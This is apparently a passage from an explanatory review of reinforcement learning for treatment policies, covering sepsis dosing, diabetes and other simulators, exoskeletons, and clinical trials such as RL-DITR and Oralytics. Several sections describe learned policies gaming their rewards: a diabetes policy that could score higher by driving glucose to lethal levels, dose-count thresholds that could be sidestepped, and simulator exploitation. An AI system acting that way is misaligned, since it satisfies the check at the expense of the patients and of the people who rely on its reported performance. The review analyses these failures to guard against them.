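The redesign cut the number of affected patients by more than three-quarters, though it remained almost three times the doctors' figure. The threshold also treats nearly equal dose changes differently. The policy's five vasopressor levels correspond to doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to the top level counts as hazardous, but a jump from 0.04 to the top, a change of 0.746, does not. A policy could therefore lower its count by giving a dose of 0.04 first, with almost no benefit to the patient. Jia and colleagues do not report whether this happened. Their figures also come from patients whom doctors were treating, and the rate could differ if the policy's own doses determined each patient's next state.

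The usual summaries of a policy don't reveal this fault well. Raghu and colleagues charted how often their policy chose each dose, and how mortality varied with the gap between recommended and actual doses. Neither chart shows the order of an individual patient's doses. Jia and colleagues explained the redesigned policy by ranking the measurements that best predicted whether it would give a vasopressor. SOFA score ranked first, which seems medically sensible. But the ranking treats every dose above zero as the same, so a policy that switched abruptly between the lowest and highest doses could produce the same ranking.

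A fully readable policy would make sudden dose changes easier for doctors to spot, since they could notice that it gives no drug to one kind of patient and the maximum dose to a similar kind. They would still need to know how often patients move from one kind to the other within four hours, which the policy does not show. Counting the dose changes in a set of real cases is quicker and also works for unreadable policies.

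### Copying the withdrawal of care

The unlabelled switch to comfort care can distort a policy as well as its evaluation. A policy trained on records in which doctors stop vasopressors as the signs of shock get worse may learn to stop them in patients with severe shock. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, presented by Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao in November 2026, calls the result toxic mimicry.

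Ren and Liao tested two deep policies trained on MIMIC-III. They altered a patient's measurements and checked whether the recommended treatment moved in the direction the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines would suggest. One policy, a Medical Decision Transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, which is close to the opposite of what a doctor would do for a patient in shock. The other policy responded sensibly. It combined conservative Q-learning with limits on its actions and extra weighting of the records, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

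Standard measures had not detected the problem. One of them was the average gap between the policy's doses and the doctors', which favors policies that copy the doctors. Fitted Q-evaluation instead estimates the policy's reward, but it learns from the same records, which do not show the change of aim.

A readable policy would expose this fault more clearly than any of the others. Any intensive-care doctor who read a rule to give less vasopressor as lactate rises would object at once. Ren and Liao found the fault in an opaque network by altering the lactate measurement, and they could have missed a similar fault involving a measurement they did not alter. Their test provides stronger evidence that the network gives bad advice than of why it does, since other patterns in the records might also have taught it to lower the dose.

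Developers can try to remove such patients before training, as the AI Clinician's team and Jia and colleagues did, but the records limit how well this works.

### Moving to another hospital

A policy without these faults may still fail at a new hospital. The AI Clinician's developers tested it on records from other hospitals, but their reply to Jeter and colleagues says those records were messy. The records contained more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions alone. Many hospitals recorded prescriptions but not the rate at which pumps had delivered the drug, and the team excluded any hospital whose data seemed doubtful.

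Jeter and colleagues saw the large number of exclusions as a sign of poor data. Komorowski and colleagues answered that real medical records are always messy and that they had applied clear, reproducible criteria. That is a fair defence of the research, but the criteria limit what the test can establish, because the hospitals that passed were those whose records suited the system. A hospital that does not record pump rates could not supply the policy with the dose of vasopressor a patient is receiving.

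The two sets of records also covered different periods. In Boston, the team had centred each record on the start of sepsis. Doing the same for the other hospitals would have taken too much computing, so the team used the first 72 hours in intensive care and included only patients whose sepsis began within 36 hours of admission. The outside test therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis later in their stay. Both databases cover intensive care, so neither shows how well the policy would work in an emergency department, where patients arrive earlier in their illness and staff have fewer test results.

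Hospitals differ in their working routines as well as their patients. In the York team's account of sepsis care, doctors set general guidance and nurses at the bedside make most of the adjustments. Wards may differ in how often they revise a dose, from every few minutes to every few hours. The insulin experiments suggest that this difference alone could make the same written policy good on one ward and harmful on another, because the right rate for the next 10 minutes can be far too high for the next two hours.

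## What do policies learn from simulated patients and users?

Hospital records never show what a different dose would have done to the same patient. A policy that trains in a simulator can try that dose and see the result, and even a fatal overdose harms no one. It can also send a simulated phone user messages throughout the day to learn when people stop reading them. The simulated person may be a set of equations for the body, a model of how people behave, or a virtual body that a second neural network has learned to move. The policy learns what works on the simulated person, which helps real people only as far as the simulation resembles them.

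### Virtual patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, so they must inject it or wear a pump. The most widely used simulator of the disease is UVA/Padova, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of the software that controls insulin pumps. Its equations describe how sugar passes through the stomach, gut and bloodstream and how insulin acts on it. The developers created 300 virtual children, adolescents and adults by drawing the numbers in these equations from distributions that describe real people with the disease. A virtual glucose sensor and pump add the errors of real devices. One day of treatment takes less than two seconds to simulate, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

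In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained deep policies on 30 virtual patients. Every five minutes, a network receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose. Its inputs don't include meals, so it has to infer them from rising glucose. Half of the network's output range means "no insulin", which makes cautious dosing easier to learn.

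The reward is the negative of a risk score, which is lowest near 140 mg/dL and reaches 25 at both 70 and 280. A fall of 70 counts as much as a rise of 140 because low blood sugar is the more immediate danger. This reward is never positive, so further steps can never raise the total. Because the simulation stopped if glucose left the range of 10 to 1,000, a policy could get a higher total by quickly driving the patient to a lethal level. The team added a penalty of 100,000 for ending a run this way. In tests on six patients, the penalty cut the rate of catastrophic failures, in which glucose fell below 5, from 4.2% to 0.2%.

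The table compares the deep policies with manual dosing and with a PID controller, a standard formula that sets the dose from the current glucose level, its past deviations from a target and its rate of change. All figures except failures are medians.

| Method | Uses meal announcements | Risk | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 | Ten-day runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | No | 8.86 | 71.7% | 1.98% | 0.12% |
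| Deep policy | No | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| Idealised manual dosing | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.60% | 0.26% |
| PID controller | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.23% | 0% |
| Deep policy | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0% | 0% |

The study's main result, a drop in risk of nearly half (from 8.34 to 4.24), came from the version that relies on meal announcements. Without them, the deep policy's risk was about a quarter lower than the PID controller's. Most of that reduction came from avoiding low blood sugar, since time in the target range hardly changed.

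Rare failures were easy to miss. In a variant that adapted one patient's policy to another patient, 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs failed. A smaller test would have found no failures, even though it covered more than 12 years of simulated treatment. The policies' performance also fluctuated during training. When the team used the last version of each policy, almost half of the test runs failed. The team reduced the failure rate to 0.07% by first discarding versions that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in a separate set of runs. The policies would fail less often with real patients, who can eat when their blood sugar drops, as the virtual patients never do.

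Fox and colleagues trained a separate policy for each virtual patient and tested it on the same patient with new meals and sensor errors. Their results are therefore evidence of how a policy performs on new days for the same patient, but provide little evidence of how it would treat a new patient.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms for insulin were developed in this one simulator, according to *GUIDE* (2026), and Frost and colleagues used it for their experiments on the timing of records. Any error in it can therefore affect much of the field. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same rise in glucose at any hour. Real patients' response to insulin varies over the day, and the 2017 version added this variation. The free software that Fox and colleagues used reproduces the 2008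 version, so nothing in the simulation would have taught their policies that breakfast and dinner may need different doses. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, used the same software and tested its deep controller on 20 virtual patients. A few learned insulin systems have gone on to trials with people.

### Digital twins

Researchers have no comparable equations for most illnesses, so some train a network on patient records to predict how a patient will change, and use it as the simulator. They often call the result a digital twin, though in its stricter sense the term means a model of one particular patient or machine, updated with new measurements. *Medical world models* (2026) observes that such a simulator can reduce the need for unsafe exploration but can also amplify bias if it is wrong. For example, confounding in the records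 carries over to the simulated patients.

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, built a digital twin without data from real patients. They wrote a program that generated 10,000 patient histories with ten features and five treatments, then trained five networks to predict each patient's next state. They scored their treatment policies inside this learned model. A high score is evidence that a policy suits the networks, which only approximate the program. The networks also cannot change any measurement by more than 5% of its range in one step. This limit keeps long simulations stable but rules out sudden collapse, which a doctor would most want a policy to handle.

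### Customers and patients as models of behaviour

RecSim, which Google researchers released in 2019, simulates the users of recommender systems. A simulated user has hidden interests, chooses among the recommended items and changes in response to them. In one example, tempting but low-quality items increase engagement at first but gradually lower the user's satisfaction, so the policy has to learn to limit them. Learning this on a real platform might mean frustrating customers for months. But the researchers wrote the rule that links poor items to lost satisfaction, so the policy can only learn what they had already assumed.

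Simulated users for dialogue systems began as hand-written rules and statistical models. Developers now mostly use language models, which can play a customer with a goal and a personality. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how closely 31 of these models resemble people. They asked 451 participants to play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, with the same customer-service agent the simulated customers used.

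The team combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, while the best simulator scored 76.0. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was also polite about three times as often as people were. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, so a developer who tested only in simulation would overestimate how often it succeeds.

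Better models may not solve this, because outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small test of 50 tasks, instructing one simulator to behave more like the participants improved some features but lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6. The automatic reward, which checks whether the customer database ends up in the expected state, was also a poor guide to people's opinions. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that this check marked as failures. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to satisfy the check regardless of what the customer thought.

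The participants were playing roles too, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to medicine. Evidence on simulated patients is thinner, partly because real consultations are private. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) therefore compares language-model patients with human actors. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 simulated consultations and judged whether a real patient could plausibly have said each line. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) created 44 virtual patients from dialogues in which doctors had played the patient. Participants identified the virtual patients' answers less often than they would have by guessing.

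These tests measure whether each answer sounds human, which is enough for some kinds of communication training. A treatment policy would also need the right mix of patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents on questionnaires including the PHQ-9, which scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. A total of 9 can come from three severe symptoms or nine mild ones. The study found that the simulated patients' individual answers differed from real people's in ways that did not show up in the totals. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that the range of behaviour of 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks was similarly unrealistic. Combining simulators with different weaknesses was a first step towards closing the gap.

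### Bodies that learn to move

Deep reinforcement learning can also produce the simulated person. In User-in-the-Box (2022), a network controls the muscles of a virtual upper body and right arm. The state includes what the virtual user sees and its sense of its own body position, the actions are muscle signals, and the reward comes from completing a task such as pointing at a target. Designers can then test an interface on the virtual user before testing it with people.

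*SIM2VR* (2024) extended the idea by training simulated users inside the same virtual-reality application that people use, which removes one source of mismatch. *MyoInteract* (2026) trains them faster, and its examples include pressing four buttons on a public display and typing on a phone-sized screen. But a simulated user can press a button successfully without moving realistically. A network rewarded only for speed may find a movement that no person would choose. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) stresses that these simulations are useful only if they reliably capture how people move.

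The most convincing transfer from simulated to real bodies involves exoskeletons, motorised frames that help the wearer move. Developers usually tune them in long sessions with each wearer. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, replaced these sessions with a virtual wearer with 208 muscles. One network learned to imitate ten-second recordings of a person walking, running and climbing stairs. Another learned which muscles would produce those movements, and a third learned to control the exoskeleton's hip motors to reduce the muscles' effort. The three trained together for about eight hours on one graphics processor.

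The exoskeleton network received only the angle and speed of each thigh, which sensors on a real wearer can measure. The team also simulated the give in the straps, because a loose strap delivers less force than the motor produces. In tests with eight people per activity, wearing the device reduced energy use by 24.3% for walking, 13.1% for running and 15.4% for climbing stairs. All the wearers were able-bodied, and Luo and colleagues say the controller can't be directly applied to people with impaired movement. The controller switches off its assistance if the wearer's hip movement departs too far from the recordings.

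Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, obtained a smaller benefit with a heavier hip device. Eight adults used 9.1% less energy walking with it than without it. The reported saving of 19.7% is relative to wearing the device switched off, which made walking harder.

### How a policy exploits a simulator

Training searches a vast number of strategies for the one with the highest score. If an error in the simulator makes a harmful strategy look good, the search is likely to find it, much as an offline learner favours the doses whose value it has most overestimated. Mistakes in the reward have the same effect, as the virtual diabetes patients showed. Yuan and colleagues anticipated such a mistake in their simulation, which rewarded hip movements that matched a recording. The exoskeleton could have earned this reward by resisting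 the wearer's hips to keep them on the recorded path, so the team switched off that part of the reward while the exoskeleton learned when to help.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) tested how much a learned simulator's training data affects the policies trained in it. When the data came from a policy optimized only for reward, new policies trained in the simulator failed on three of four tasks outside it. When the researchers instead collected data to make the simulator reliable under a range of policies, the new policies came close to the best possible result on all four. The four tasks were themselves standard computer simulations, so the gap between a learned simulator and a physical system could be wider.

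### The antibiotic ward

Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, give an example of a reward that misfired. Antibiotics cure patients but also favour resistant bacteria, which can spread to others. The simulated ward has 200 patients, a fifth of them infected at the start, and lasts 30 days. A deep policy chooses among three invented drugs for each patient every day. Its reward covers treatment success, cost and adverse effects, and subtracts a penalty for resistance:

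penalty = η × [ patient's resistant share + 20 × (ward average)² ]

With the penalty strength η (eta) set to 0.4, the main policy ended the month with an average resistant share (the fraction of a patient's bacteria that are resistant) of 48%, compared with 63% under random prescribing. It cured 48% of infected patients, compared with 33%, while choosing the strongest drug more often than random prescribing did.

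Lee and Liu also trained policies with the penalty η set to 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The policy with the highest penalty ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the other trained policies, although it still did better than random prescribing and two fixed rules. It had almost stopped using the strongest drug, which in this simulation is also the most effective against resistant bacteria. Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections then cleared slowly and had more time to spread.

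That explains the outcome on the ward but not why training produced such a policy. The other policies ended with less resistance and more cures, so they would probably have scored higher even under the reward with the strongest penalty, and training may have settled on a poor strategy. If half of a patient's bacteria and half of the ward's are resistant, the penalty is 2.2 with η at 0.4 and 19.25 with η at 3.5. About nine-tenths of it comes from the ward average, which a single prescription hardly changes. A larger penalty may therefore have made it harder for the network to learn which prescriptions were good. The result could also be due to chance, because the team trained only one policy at each setting.

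The reward also shaped the policy's seemingly sensible prescribing. It added 15 points for giving the strongest drug to a severe case and subtracted 80 for giving it to a mild one. The main policy gave the strongest drug to nearly all severe cases and the cheapest to about 97% of mild ones. Nobody has checked the simulation against hospital data, so its results are better evidence about reward design than about prescribing.

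### Narrowing the gap to reality

Engineers call the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the world the simulation-to-reality gap. One common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them. Luo and colleagues varied the exoskeleton's mass, friction and sensor delay, as well as the wearer's muscle strength. Too much variation makes a policy overcautious, because it must cope with every possible body. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes this problem in robotics.

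Randomisation also helps only with features that somebody thought to vary. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) trained a policy to treat simulated patients with high blood pressure, using one fixed assumption about how often treatment actions would be available. This policy lowered blood pressure by 11.3 mmHg, compared with 13.9 mmHg for a policy that took availability into account. The fixed-assumption policy couldn't take advantage of additional actions when they became available.

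Calibration adjusts the simulator until its output matches real measurements. The 2017 diabetes simulator was calibrated with detailed measurements of how people process a meal, and its daily glucose curves came close to those of real patients. Calibration is weakest for treatments that nobody has tried, since there are no real measurements to match. A real system can also drift after calibration while the simulator stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes this problem in particle accelerators. Engineers can then fine-tune the policy on a small amount of real data, though with patients this means letting it learn from actual treatment.

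Developers can also test a policy in a simulator it never trained in. This is a stronger test than using new virtual patients from the original simulator, because those patients share its equations and any mistakes in them. Other diabetes simulators exist, including one that models the effects of exercise, according to *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*. A policy that fails in one of them may have exploited a quirk of the original. Success in several simulators is more reassuring, but they can share a wrong assumption.

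Simulation can also understate how well an algorithm works on people. *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (Tagliaferri and Kang, 2026) describes a controller that helps the wearer stay upright when the floor moves. It was trained on a virtual person based on about two minutes of recordings from one volunteer. In simulation, the controller let the wearer withstand a 4% larger movement without stepping. Among five healthy people who supplied no training data, the average gain was 11.8%, and lighter people tended to benefit more. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms that handle unannounced meals, most of which do not use reinforcement learning. Simulated tests generally produced more false meal detections than tests on people did. Developers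 therefore cannot simply subtract a safety margin from a simulated result, because the error may go in either direction and vary between measures.

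## What has happened when learned policies were tried on real patients?

Researchers have tested a few learned policies on patients, rather than only in simulators or on old records. The clearest example that used deep reinforcement learning is insulin dosing in hospital. Prospective testing has barely begun in sepsis, the most studied problem. The largest and most carefully documented trials tested phone prompts chosen by much simpler algorithms.

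### Insulin for hospital patients

People with type 2 diabetes respond poorly to their own insulin, and many eventually need injections. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with the disease. The team trained it on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. One deep network, the patient model, learned to predict how a patient's blood sugar would change. A second network, the policy, learned to choose doses by trying them on the patient model. Its training rewarded keeping the predicted blood sugar in a healthy range and penalised doses that differed from the doctors' own.

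The patient model's glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, a large error relative to the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL). The team therefore tested the policy in stages before letting it influence treatment. In 40 past cases, RL-DITR's doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

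The trial took place in 2022, with 16 patients for up to five days each. A doctor reviewed the recommendations twice a day and could reject any of them. Patients spent 61.4% of the time in the target range on the first day and 85.5% on the last, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

The trial had no control group, so it is hard to credit the improvement to the policy. The patients had come into hospital because their diabetes was poorly controlled, and they ate standard meals while staff adjusted their insulin. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that ordinary adjustment by clinicians would lower average blood sugar by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting point of about 11. With RL-DITR it fell by 2.5, from 11.1 to 8.6. The trial is reasonable evidence that doctors can work with the system, but it gives no reason to think the system doses better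 than they do.

An overlapping team had already obtained a similar result without reinforcement learning. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested iNCDSS, a system that used XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the right dose from past records. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a later version at three hospitals.

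| Study | Patients | Comparison | Result | Recommendations that doctors adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | None | Blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | 90.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 23 | None | Blood sugar fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L | 97.8% |
| Ying and colleagues | 149 | Senior doctors | In range 76.4% of the time, against 73.6% under the doctors | 98.9% |

The randomised trial is by far the strongest of the three. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The team had decided beforehand to call the system "noninferior" if the interval stayed above −6, so the result supports the claim that it was about as good as senior doctors over five days. No patient in either group had a glucose reading below 40 mg/dL.

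But this trial may not have tested reinforcement learning. If the 2025 version still used the XGBoost model, it learned to predict doses rather than learning from rewards. The labels on such systems don't reliably show which method they use. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers diverse methods. *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024) likewise found a system for mealtime insulin noninferior to physician care, but "learning-based control" could refer to several methods.

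Adoption rates also make the results harder to interpret. Zhao points out that a trial measures the joint policy formed by the system and the clinicians who accept, change or ignore its advice. Doctors rejected about one in ten of RL-DITR's recommendations. If those included the dangerous ones, the doctors were partly responsible for the good safety record. An adoption rate near 99% could mean that the doses were excellent or that busy doctors had stopped checking them closely.

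### Sepsis and the silent trial

A silent trial runs a system on live patient data without showing its advice to clinicians. It can reveal faults that do not show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that arrives too late to use, and experts can examine the recommended doses for current patients without putting them at risk. It cannot show whether the doses would help, because nobody receives them. It also tests a policy only one step at a time, because once the doctor gives a different dose, what happens next follows from the doctor's choice rather than the policy's.

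The AI Clinician, which uses a table instead of a neural network, has reached roughly this stage. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* outlines two studies. In the first, XP1, researchers ran the system in "shadow mode" and showed batches of de-identified patient data to off-duty intensive-care clinicians. They aimed to connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety on current British patients. Imperial College London's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of 15 for the study.

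XP2 was to put the system on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. Its target of 64 participants included both doctors and patients. The doctors would see the system's advice but still prescribe as they thought best. According to MedPath, a directory of trials, the researchers planned to ask the doctors whether the dose seemed right, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The plan excluded patients whose doctors had ruled out vasopressors or other full treatment, which would keep out many of the comfort-care cases that distort old records.

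XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, but Imperial College London last updated the study's registry entry that February, and the registry lists its status as unknown. No results from either study appear to have been published, so there is no published evidence that the AI Clinician has benefited real patients, eight years after its developers announced it.

Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a handful of intensive-care doctors and nurses in London and asked some of them about the AI Clinician's advice on one real case, a 45-year-old woman on a ventilator. Four hours into her treatment, the system recommended a twentieth of the vasopressor dose she had received and about six times the fluid. Nurses objected that so much fluid could overload a patient who was passing little urine. A junior doctor would have followed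 the system on a night shift only if it agreed with the doctor's own view, and advice used that way would have little effect on treatment, good or bad.

Other reviews report the same shortage. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes most of the evidence on individualised fluids as retrospective, and *From Protocols to Phenotypes* (2026) reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. VASSPR does not address this shortage because it did not test a learned policy.

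An early exception came from anaesthesia. In 2014, Brett Moore and colleagues reported that a reinforcement learning controller had set the dose of propofol, a common anaesthetic, for healthy volunteers and kept them close to the intended depth of unconsciousness. The controller did not use deep learning, and the volunteers were not having surgery.

### Messages that encourage healthy habits

In the first, six-week HeartSteps trial, software that did not learn decided at random, with fixed probabilities, whether to send each of 44 adults a suggestion to move, up to five times a day. Suggestions at first raised the number of steps in the next half-hour by about two-thirds, but the effect faded. Over the whole trial, the increase averaged 14% and narrowly missed statistical significance. The fading effect shows why learning might help, since a system that sent fewer, better-timed messages might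 keep people's attention for longer. Later versions of HeartSteps added a bandit algorithm to choose when to send suggestions.

REINFORCE, published in 2024, used reinforcement learning to choose the wording of text messages about taking diabetes medicine. It randomised 60 people to receive these messages or none, and electronic pill bottles recorded when they took their tablets. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). Because the control group received no messages, the trial cannot separate the effect of using reinforcement learning to choose the wording from the effect of being reminded.

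PEARL, a much larger trial, included the missing comparison. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group received no extra messages, and the other three received one a day. The message's theme and time were chosen at random in one group, by fixed rules based on a questionnaire in another, and by a bandit that learned from everyone's step counts in the third. The bandit used XGBoost to predict the response to each of 12 options. The participants were not patients, and they could switch the messages off.

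| The learning group compared with | Extra steps a day in month 1 | Extra steps a day in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Messages chosen by fixed rules | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

In the first month, the learning group did better than people who received the same kinds of message without any learning. By the second month, which the team had chosen for its main analysis, the evidence for that advantage was weak. None of the team's four primary comparisons reached significance, and the gain of 210 steps over no messages was not among them. The analysis covers only the 57% of participants who were eligible and wore their trackers enough.

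The algorithm may have had little chance to outperform random messaging. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that 70% to 80% of the messages in the learning group were chosen at random, although another sentence in their description implies 20% to 30%. If the formula is right, the learning group and the random group received largely the same treatment.

All these systems learned from patients' behaviour, because health changes too slowly to guide a daily choice. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (2026), a pilot study of pelvic exercises after prostate surgery, explains that it rewarded the system when patients completed their exercises rather than when they leaked less urine, because leakage improves late and varies greatly between patients.

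### Oralytics and Thompson sampling

Oralytics is a program that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. An electric toothbrush with sensors records each session, and a phone app delivers prompts. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*, by Trella, Zhang and colleagues, describes a registered trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, a reinforcement learning algorithm decided whether to send each patient a prompt before their usual brushing time. No clinician reviewed these decisions, but patients could ignore the prompts.

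Oralytics is an online system, so its policy changed during the trial. At its centre is an estimate of the advantage of a prompt, meaning how much more reward the algorithm expects if it sends one than if it does not:

advantage = β₀ + β₁ × (time of day) + β₂ × (recent brushing) + β₃ × (recent prompts) + β₄ × (opened the app yesterday)

The algorithm learns the five weights, β₀ to β₄, by Thompson sampling, a method that experiments more when its estimates are less certain. For each weight, it keeps a range of plausible values and a probability for each value. The researchers set the starting ranges from earlier studies. At each decision, the algorithm uses the ranges to calculate the probability that the advantage is above zero, then uses that as the probability of sending a prompt. New data narrow the ranges.

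Suppose the algorithm estimates that a prompt adds 5 seconds of good brushing in some situation, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The probability that the true advantage is above zero is about 69%, so the algorithm sends a prompt 69% of the time and learns from both choices. If later data leave the estimate at 5 seconds but cut the standard deviation to 2.5, the probability rises to about 98%, and the algorithm rarely tries withholding the prompt.

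Trella and colleagues changed the standard method in two ways. First, Oralytics uses a smooth curve, so a slight advantage raises the chance of a prompt only slightly, whereas the standard method treats an advantage of a tenth of a second the same as one of ten seconds because both are above zero. The curve makes the policy more likely to settle on similar choices if someone repeats the trial. Second, because Oralytics is a bandit and people tire of prompts, the reward combines the quality of the next brushing session with an estimate of how a prompt now will affect later sessions.

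### What the trial demanded of the algorithm

The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial and requires researchers to register such trials in advance. The algorithm was part of the treatment being tested, so the registration had to include its design. If engineers had kept adjusting the algorithm during the trial, nobody could have said exactly what the participants had received. The researchers therefore fixed the learning procedure beforehand and let only the weights change. The software updated the weights automatically every Sunday, using all the data collected up to then.

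They also had to decide in advance how the system would handle failures. Each morning the software sent every phone a new 70-day schedule of prompts, so a phone that lost its connection could follow the last schedule it had. If the software could not produce a schedule from the policy, it chose each prompt by the equivalent of a coin toss. If a participant's data were missing or damaged, the software stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

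An automatic monitoring system detected faults and triggered these fallbacks. It recorded 15 incidents, and the trial used all three fallbacks. On four days the whole learning service went down, affecting 23 or 24 people each time. The precautions did not catch a separate engineering fault that ruined the data of seven participants and left 72 for analysis. A hospital that let a policy adjust drug doses would need similar plans, though choosing insulin doses at random would not be an acceptable fallback.

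### Why these teams chose simple models

Each Oralytics participant provided data on only 140 decisions, and brushing varies widely from day to day for reasons unrelated to the prompts. A deep network trained on so little data could easily fit noise, and it would do so during the trial, with nobody checking each week's update. RL-DITR's networks, by contrast, were trained on 119,941 days of treatment, and their developers could test them at length before using them with the first patient. The PEARL team tried several bandit methods in a pilot and chose one partly because it was easy to interpret.

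Because data were scarce, Oralytics also used one set of weights for everybody. When Trella and colleagues re-ran the trial in a simulator built from its data, this shared model produced an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing, compared with 69.4 for separate models for each person. They conclude that sharing was worthwhile. The difference matters little for dental health, but it suggests that 70 days were too short for personal models to improve on the shared one.

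The simple form has drawbacks. If two people brush at the same times and equally well, the shared model treats them alike, even if prompts help one and annoy the other. A sum of separate terms also cannot express a rule such as "recent prompts matter only in the evening" unless a researcher adds a term for it. A deep network could learn such a rule from enough data.

In return, a person can read the whole Oralytics policy. Five weights, the uncertainty around them and the smooth curve give the chance of a prompt in every possible situation, including ones that have never occurred. A negative weight on recent prompts, for example, means the algorithm estimates that people who have had many prompts respond less to the next one. PEARL's boosted trees are harder to follow, and its team could report which inputs mattered most (earlier step counts, weight and age) but could not write the policy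 on one line. Even with Oralytics, a reader sees only the current week's policy, and whether a prompt arrives on a given day is partly chance.

So far, the deep policy for insulin has worked with doctors approving each dose. The algorithms that acted alone have been simple, and their mistakes caused only brief annoyance. Nobody has yet reported a trial comparing a readable policy with a deep one on the same patients.

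The Oralytics algorithm's weights were readable, but it took further testing to judge whether they reflected real effects. As the trial went on, the algorithm estimated with steadily increasing confidence that morning prompts helped people who had brushed poorly, had received several prompts and had not opened the app the day before. To test this, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation. The confidence of the estimate often rose just as high in the simulations, so the pattern was probably chance. The same test supported two other findings. Evening prompts helped poor brushers who had received few prompts and had not opened the app, and morning prompts did not help people who already brushed almost ideally, had received several prompts and had used the app the day before.

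These tests concern what the algorithm learned. The researchers had already planned a separate analysis of whether Oralytics improved people's brushing, and they scheduled a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, for spring 2025.

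## Can a policy be built so that people can read it?

The Oralytics policy is readable because it makes a yes-or-no decision with only five weights. It is harder to keep a policy that short when it chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Some researchers train a neural network and then approximate it with a decision tree. Others skip the network and either limit the policy to a few disputed decisions or start from a tree that describes what doctors already do.

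### Copying a network into a tree

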